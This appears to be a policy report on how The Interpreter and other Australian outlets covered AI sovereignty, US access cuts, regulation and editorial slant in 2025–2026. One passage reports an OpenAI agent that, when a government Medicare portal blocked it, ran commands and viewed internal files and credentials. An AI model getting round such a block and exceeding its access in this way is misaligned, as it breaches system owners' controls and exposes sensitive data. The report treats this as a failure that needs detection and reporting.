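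Minerals give a seller power only if buyers cannot easily go elsewhere, which often depends on who processes the ore. They also work slowly as a threat, since a laboratory might not notice a shortage until it needed new chips, whereas Washington's order took effect within hours. Withholding supplies from the United States would also endanger the alliance, which is supposed to be one of Australia's assets. Offering secure supply in exchange for access seems much more realistic.

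### Set legal conditions on access to the market

In *Australia bets on old laws to manage new AI risks*, written the week the National AI Plan was launched, Gribble calls the plan's reliance on existing laws "a structural gamble". He argues that a single AI system can raise problems of privacy, competition, employment and national security at once, and that Ayres had not explained how Australia would manage such overlapping risks. Gribble expects these problems to appear first in workplaces, where software sets rosters and monitors staff. He also warns that if Australia waits while the United States, the European Union, Britain and Singapore write rules, it will end up subject to their rules. He calls for sovereign AI as well as new laws.

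*Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media*, from 24 November 2026, relies more on Australia's position as a customer. AI companies expect much of their future growth to come from rich markets like Australia, so the government can require them to meet conditions before they operate there. Local governments can add requirements through zoning and permits for data centres. The article accepts that a company might ignore one country's conditions, but argues that it would struggle to ignore those of a whole bloc. Other contributors make the same point about ASEAN.

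Its main example is the Philippines. In November the Marcos government declined, for now, to sign a deal for new data centres that would operate under US law, although it had already joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains. The next day Donald Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres overseas.

The Philippine decision shows that a smaller country can refuse an American offer, but not yet that refusing gets better terms. It also concerns hosting data centres, not selling AI to the public. Trump's threat matters more for Australia, because Albanese's argument depends on companies wanting to build there. If Washington makes building abroad too expensive, Canberra loses that leverage and can bargain only with access to Australian customers.

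### Two readings of the Medicare intrusion

Cory Alpert, who served in the Biden White House and now researches AI and democracy at the University of Melbourne, published *Hostile acts without intent* the day after Albanese's announcement. Alpert argues that governments have treated a company's home country as a guide to how its AI will behave. If the agent had been Russian or Chinese, Australia would have assumed that someone chose to attack. This agent came from an ally's company, and apparently neither Washington nor OpenAI had ordered the intrusion.

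Alpert worries most about a crisis in which leaders have minutes to tell an accident from an attack. He describes US forces preparing to intercept a ship in the Middle East because of an incorrect AI-generated assessment that China was using it to move parts of a nuclear weapon. Officials checked the intelligence in time. The case supports his demand for human judgement, but the AI took no action itself; people nearly acted on its mistake.

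He goes too far in writing that the Medicare agent acted "of its own volition". OpenAI chose to run the test and gave the agent its task. Nobody ordered the intrusion, but a law can hold people responsible for the decisions that allowed it.

*The AI alarm is loud. The incident response is too quiet*, from 12 October, is more about how long everyone took to react. OpenAI told Australia three months after the event, in an email to an agency's general inbox, and nobody opened it for five days. Kwon admitted that the company's handling was "not good enough" and that it should have notified the authorities at once, before it knew every detail. The article argues that governments and companies should detect such incidents sooner, establish what happened and tell the people who need to respond.

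A reporting rule would have shortened only part of the delay. The Straits Times reports that new regulations may require AI companies to disclose breaches by their products, mirroring a 72-hour rule that already applies to firms that suffer an intrusion. OpenAI says it learned of the breach in August. If the 72 hours had started then, Canberra would probably have heard weeks earlier. But the agent had entered the portal on 18 June, so at least six weeks had already passed. To shorten that earlier period, companies would have to monitor their agents while they run.

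The same article calls a slowdown in AI development unrealistic. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities were advancing faster than the industry's ability to control them. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. The article argues that neither China nor the United States will slow down first, because China sees the call as an attempt to preserve American dominance and Trump fears losing ground to China.

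This is a forecast about politics, and it doesn't address Amodei's concern about control. Faster reporting helps after an agent has done something wrong. That was good enough for a portal of aggregate statistics, but it would help much less if the first serious failure did irreversible damage. Pacing is meant to leave time to find such failures before companies build the next system. Alpert mentions the suspicion that the warnings were made for commercial advantage ahead of Anthropic's share sale. But more than 1,100 AI company employees had already signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026. The letter asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does more of the work of building AI.

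Amodei's proposals are also narrower than the word "slowdown" suggests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he opposed a general pause but wanted outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. Congress could impose all of this on American companies without China's agreement. But the Asia Society estimated the American lead at two to three months, so one such wait could use up most of it if China did not wait too.

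Another Interpreter article, *AI needs trust*, from 28 September, addresses that obstacle, arguing that AI arms control will fail unless countries can verify each other's commitments and that Australia could help provide the verification. Better detection of what AI systems do might eventually help too, so a government that doubts a slowdown will happen still has reason to invest in ways to verify one.

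### The chance of another cut-off

How much Australia should spend on independence depends partly on whether the US government will cut access again. Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot, academics at Queensland University of Technology, think it will. They point out that US export law applies to any frontier model hosted in the United States, whoever makes it. Some experts doubt that the law covers remote access, but the academics expect the US government to change the regulations if it loses on that point.

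The reason for the June order also suggests that it could happen again. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the most serious finding in the Amazon report. Anthropic is not neutral about its own product, but if it is right, the government acted on evidence that could apply to almost any new model. Early testing by US officials should make a sudden recall less likely, but it also gives them more say over a release before foreigners have access. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

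The June cut lasted 19 days and affected models that most customers had used for three days at most, while older ones stayed available. Losing a model that a hospital or government department had relied on for a year would do much more harm. To estimate the harm, an agency could switch off its main American model for a week and record which work stopped.

### The price of independence

Estimates of the cost differ because people mean different things by independence. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* calls the cost of reaching the frontier prohibitive. Hyland-Wood and colleagues set a lower goal: ensuring that no single government can cut Australians off from AI. They cite Apertus, an open model that Switzerland released in September 2025, as an example of what a country can do without starting from scratch.

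They also report that France put a further €655 million, about A$1 billion, into national AI after the access cut, on top of roughly €2.5 billion since 2018. The new money alone is more than thirty times the A$29.9 million for Australia's AI Safety Institute. The institute was never meant to build models, so Australia would need a separate and much larger budget to do that. A fallback, such as an open model on Australian servers and contracts with suppliers in more than one country, would cost far less than a frontier model. Whether that is enough depends on how well the open model does the jobs agencies need, which they could test before spending much.

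### Australia's weight as a market

Albanese and the November article both cite Australia's ban on social media for children under 16 as proof that the country can lead. Albanese says more than 20 countries have introduced or are introducing their own age limits. That is good evidence that other governments will copy an Australian rule, but weaker evidence that the rule works. In a July 2026 opinion article from New Zealand, Ross Stitt mentions reports that most children get around the ban.

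The companies' behaviour is more encouraging for Canberra. Australia has refused to let OpenAI and Anthropic bypass copyright law when they train models, yet both still had partners for very large data centres there when the Medicare news broke. OpenAI's Sydney project with the Australian firm NextDC would have a capacity of 612 megawatts, and Anthropic's planned Queensland site would have 2.16 gigawatts. OpenAI and NextDC said they would comply with planning restrictions. Both projects still needed government approval, which officials could withhold.

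But even a company that accepts every Australian condition must obey an American order. No promise from Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running for its Australian customers on 12 June. Such conditions can therefore help with copyright, energy, safety and incident reporting, but protection against another cut-off has to come from an agreement with Washington or a model that Australia can run independently of Washington. The standards legislation due early in 2027 will test the rest of the argument, especially if Trump carries out his threat to tax data centres abroad and companies have to choose between building on Australia's terms and staying in the United States.

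## The site's slant and its influence on policy

Contributors to The Interpreter disagree about export controls, sovereign AI and Australian law. The site could still have a slant if its editors publish often on some subjects and rarely on others. Counting the articles on each subject is a rough way to check.

### Two samples of articles

The Interpreter's technology archive listed fifty articles from 9 July to early December 2025. Thirteen mention AI in the headline or the one-line summary, and eight of the others are about minerals.

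A second sample, from July to November 2026, also happens to have thirteen AI articles. Neither sample is complete, because the 2025 list leaves out anything the editors filed under other topics and the 2026 sample has very little from July and August.

| Sorted by | Group | 2025 sample | 2026 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Australian policy | 2 | 6 |
| Subject | International rules and weapons | 3 | 3 |
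| Subject | Rivalry between major powers | 3 | 2 |
| Subject | Other uses and effects of AI | 5 | 2 |
| Recommendation | Rules, conditions or verification | 5 | 5 |
| Recommendation | A stronger national position, or wider use of AI | 3 | 3 |
| Recommendation | Less regulation | 0 | 0 |
| Recommendation | A warning, an explanation or other advice | 5 | 5 |

Sorting the articles involves some judgement, especially for 2025, where it relies mostly on headlines and summaries. Another reader might put two or three articles in different groups.

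The rise in articles on Australian policy probably reflects the news. Albanese gave his speech on AI standards in July 2026, and two of the six articles are about the Medicare intrusion. Individual writers also have a large effect on samples this small. Ian Gribble and Jonathan Ping each wrote two of the thirteen articles in the 2025 sample, so together they account for almost a third of it.

### State strategy or technical safety

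None of the 26 articles is mainly about technical safety research, which covers how to train, test and monitor AI models so that they do what their developers intend. Most discuss what governments should do. This is a clear preference, though an expected one for a foreign affairs magazine with an 850-word limit.

The editors do publish pieces on technical failures when a government is involved. *The AI alarm is loud*, on the Medicare intrusion, is a nine-minute read, three times as long as *US-China: The AI rivalry that surpasses summitry*. It explains that the OpenAI agent was looking for figures on skin-disease medicines in the state of Victoria. When the website blocked it, the agent ran commands, viewed internal files and credentials, and saved files.

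That is more technical detail than most Interpreter articles give, but the author uses it to argue for faster detection and reporting, not for research into why the agent worked around the block. The article also says Europeans have rejected the idea of slowing AI development, to support its view that a slowdown is unrealistic. Its source is a Politico report on Europe's technology industry, which has a commercial reason to reject the idea.

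### Regional or American views

Australia or Southeast Asia is the main subject of six articles in the 2025 sample and seven in the 2026 sample, together half of the total. The site gives the region more attention than a general news outlet would. It is harder to tell whether the site prefers the region's views, because an article about Asia can take an American position, and vice versa.

*US-China*, for example, takes Washington's aim of staying ahead for granted. *The AI "enthusiasm" gap is a dangerous misnomer* is mostly about American democracy, and Cory Alpert, who wrote about the Medicare intrusion, used to work in the White House. Even *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance*, which favours regional rules, takes seriously an American proposal, Amodei's call for a coalition of democracies to lead AI development. It finds his logic strong but asks who would count as a democracy,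 and whether Türkiye and India would be included.

### Regulation or free markets

Ten of the 26 articles recommend rules, conditions or verification, and none mainly recommends less regulation. *The quiet regionalisation* argues that "some form of binding governance is better than none at all". That claim is too strong, since a badly drafted treaty can be harder to correct than a voluntary guideline. The article acknowledges that different standards in different blocs could make it difficult for AI developers to comply.

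Some evidence points the other way. Vikas Kumar warned that rigid rules might not suit the next generation of AI, and William Topping blamed cautious regulators for confusion in hospitals and schools, though his March 2026 article falls outside both samples. Other contributors want people to use AI more. Articles in the 2025 sample support using it to supervise consumer credit in Indonesia and for tobacco control across Southeast Asia, and *Claude for Clausewitz?* encourages foreign-policy analysts to test their arguments with a chatbot.

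Neither sample includes a straightforward case for leaving AI to companies and existing law, even though relying on existing law was the Australian government's policy in December 2025. Tim Ayres launched that policy at the Lowy Institute, and The Interpreter published Gribble's criticism of it the next day. The timing is evidence that the site does not protect ministers who speak at the institute.

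The editors also publish articles that contradict each other. *US-China* describes a fierce rivalry that no summit will end. Less than two months earlier, the Lowy Institute's *Trump-Xi summit*, which is about diplomacy, not AI, said the ceremony in Washington was so elaborate that "one is apt to forget" the two powers are supposed to be competing. Sam Roggeveen and David Tan had already disagreed in January about whether AI is like the nuclear arms race.

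The slant therefore seems to lie mostly in which subjects appear, with a milder preference for regulation. The counts cannot show whether the editors cause it. The site may publish few articles on technical safety or in defence of free markets because few people pitch them. A list of rejected drafts would settle this, but outsiders cannot see one.

### How other Australian institutions responded to the June access cut

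In June 2026, the US government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. Writers at several Australian institutions then faced the same question, which makes their views easier to compare. The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), published at least three responses within three weeks.

Jamie Morse, in The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* (2026), argued that a country either has access to a foreign model or does not, with no gradual decline in between. Morse wanted Australia to identify the capabilities it must control and use procurement, investment and regulation to build them at home. Morse ended by warning that "managed dependency is not enough". A day later, The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options* (2026) put more emphasis on access and urged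 the government to secure it quickly.

The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* (2026) went further and called for a model that Australia owns. The government would first decide which essential systems, such as payments and the electricity grid, must keep running through any shock. It would then require technology companies building data centres in Australia to reserve some computing power for the country. It would also buy a stake in an Australian developer and become its main customer. The article's example is Mistral, a French company that supplies AI to France's armed forces on infrastructure that France controls.

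The United States Studies Centre, a research centre at the University of Sydney, took nearly the opposite view. In June it argued that Australia should try to influence how the United States shares models with its allies. Merchant (2026), in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report for the centre, turned this into a negotiating plan. Merchant wants Australia to have the same models that Americans have at home, and reliable computing power inside Australia for sensitive uses. The government would seek these terms in three sets of negotiations:

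1. In a technology agreement with Washington, Australia would ask for an exemption from export controls on frontier models. The AUKUS partnership is the precedent, because the United States already exempts Australia from some defence export licences.
2. In agreements with the leading AI companies, it would ask for prompt access to new models, including on classified systems, and for Australian customers to get the same treatment as American ones.
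3. With data centre companies, it would offer land, energy and stable planning rules in return for commitments on capacity, continuity and price.

Merchant opposes building an Australian model, even with the A$4.5–5 billion over five years that one proposal calls for. She argues that a model that lags behind the frontier could not replace American ones if Washington restricted access, and that importing is cheaper if access stays open.

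This argument works for jobs such as cyber defence, where a second-best model may be nearly useless against an attacker who has the best one. It doesn't work for jobs such as running a payments system or a welfare office, where there is no such opponent and an older model that keeps running would be much better than none. The Strategist's article is about this second kind of job, and it accepts that an Australian model would not be at the frontier. A government could reasonably follow Merchant on defence and keep a modest Australian model for essential services.

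Merchant's plan also depends on Washington keeping its promises. She argues that public agreements and American data centres in Australia would make it politically damaging for Washington to cut Australia off. But Washington issued the June order even though it disrupted American users too. She notes that the United States suspended a similar technology deal with Britain over unrelated trade issues, so she wants Australia's deal to stand alone.

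Writers at the three institutions also disagree about critical minerals. Morse thinks bargaining with them implies a threat to withhold supplies, which a middle power cannot make convincingly. *Power dilution and the AI chokepoint*, in The Interpreter, proposes that Australia use its minerals to gain a stake in the AI industry. Merchant calls threats "incoherent" for a close ally and would offer dependable supply instead. Among the minerals she assesses, only neodymium and praseodymium, two metals used in magnets, give Australia a large enough projected share of processing outside China to matter. Gallium could join them if Australia expanded its refining.

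That kind of ranking is hard to fit into a short opinion article. The Interpreter's contributors raised many of the same ideas, but Merchant's report gives officials much more to work with. The Interpreter had no distinctive position on this. Its contributors' views ranged from support for building sovereign AI where possible to doubt that there is any single thing to own.

### Readers and citations

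An article influences policy only if it changes a decision, or at least how officials think about one. Readership figures show only that people could have seen it. The Lowy Institute's figures for The Interpreter work out at about 3.8 million unique page views a year. ASPI (2026) reports more than 4.5 million page views for The Strategist in 2024–25, when it published 995 articles. Unique page views usually count repeated views of a page in one visit only once, so the two sites may have audiences of similar size. Neither figure separates articles on AI from the rest, or officials from other readers.

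The Lowy Institute also counts about 170,000 media citations between 2021 and 2026. The total covers the whole institute's commentary, research and events, so readers can learn little from it about The Interpreter and nothing about its AI articles.

ASPI makes a more specific claim about its own site, The Strategist. According to the site's account of its history, ministerial advisers regularly include its posts in briefing notes. If so, some articles do reach ministers' offices, but the account gives no examples and ASPI has an interest in appearing influential.

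The best places to look for similar evidence about The Interpreter are Hansard (the record of parliamentary debates), parliamentary inquiry reports and government papers. A citation there would prove that someone involved in policy had read the article, and the surrounding text would show whether they used its argument or only a fact from it. A systematic search for the site's AI articles would be worthwhile.

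Academic citations are easier to find, but they can be misleading. Switaj and Ping (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Geopolitics*, cite two Interpreter articles. One is an article on DeepSeek by Ping, who also edits the journal. The other is Gribble's *Australia's AI choice*, which the reference list credits to the Lowy Institute instead, so a reader could easily mistake one contributor's opinion for the institute's position. Conffab, a site for technology professionals, also reposted Gribble's article, which shows some reach outside foreign policy but doesn't show any in government.

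Some contributors, such as Gribble and Alpert, have worked in government or advise on strategy. They may well have useful contacts, but their articles may not have influenced an official who follows their private advice.

*New Media and Australia's National Security Debate* judges Australia's policy blogs to be occasionally influential. That seems plausible, but the judgement covers a group of blogs and predates the current debate on AI by several years. There is little evidence that The Interpreter has influenced AI policy, though it may have had some influence, since officials rarely explain in public what they have read.

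### When a recommendation becomes policy

Gribble called for AI-specific laws in December 2025, and seven months later Albanese announced mandatory standards. Other explanations for the announcement are at least as good as the article's influence. The government had considered mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI before Gribble wrote, and the June access cut had changed the politics of AI before Albanese's announcement.

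The size of the site's output also makes its influence hard to measure. The Interpreter's articles recommend so many different things that a contributor may well have suggested something like any policy a government adopts. Counting only the matches would make the site look influential even if no official had ever read it. A fair test would also count the recommendations that governments ignored.

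The Interpreter's *The prime minister has opened the right AI debate*, The Strategist's article on an Australian model and Merchant's report all call for companies that build data centres in Australia to provide computing power in return. If the standards legislation due in 2027 includes such a condition, The Interpreter, The Strategist and Merchant could all claim credit, and so could officials who thought of it independently.

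Better evidence would be a minister citing the article, an official describing in an interview how it changed a draft, or a bill adopting a detail found only in the article.

### The Lowy Institute Poll

The Lowy Institute Poll, an annual survey of Australians' views on foreign policy, is separate from The Interpreter, but Clare Caldwell and Sam Roggeveen, who edit the site, also helped edit the poll's *2025 Report* (2025). An outside research company managed the fieldwork.

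According to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% of Australians polled in 2026 thought AI's potential risks to society outweighed its potential benefits, up from 52% in 2024. The share who thought the opposite fell from 45% to 34%. Lyons-Jones, who oversees the poll, reports that the pattern holds across age, education and income groups.

The Interpreter is very unlikely to have caused this change. A specialist site would probably affect its own readers most, and they are unlikely to be spread evenly across the population. News coverage and people's own experience with AI are more likely causes.

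The poll could influence policy by showing politicians that regulating AI might be popular. But its question covers only the balance of risks and benefits, so it does not show which rules Australians want or how much they would give up for them. If a minister cites the 64%, that is not evidence that anyone in government has read The Interpreter's articles on AI, because the figure comes from the institute's survey research.
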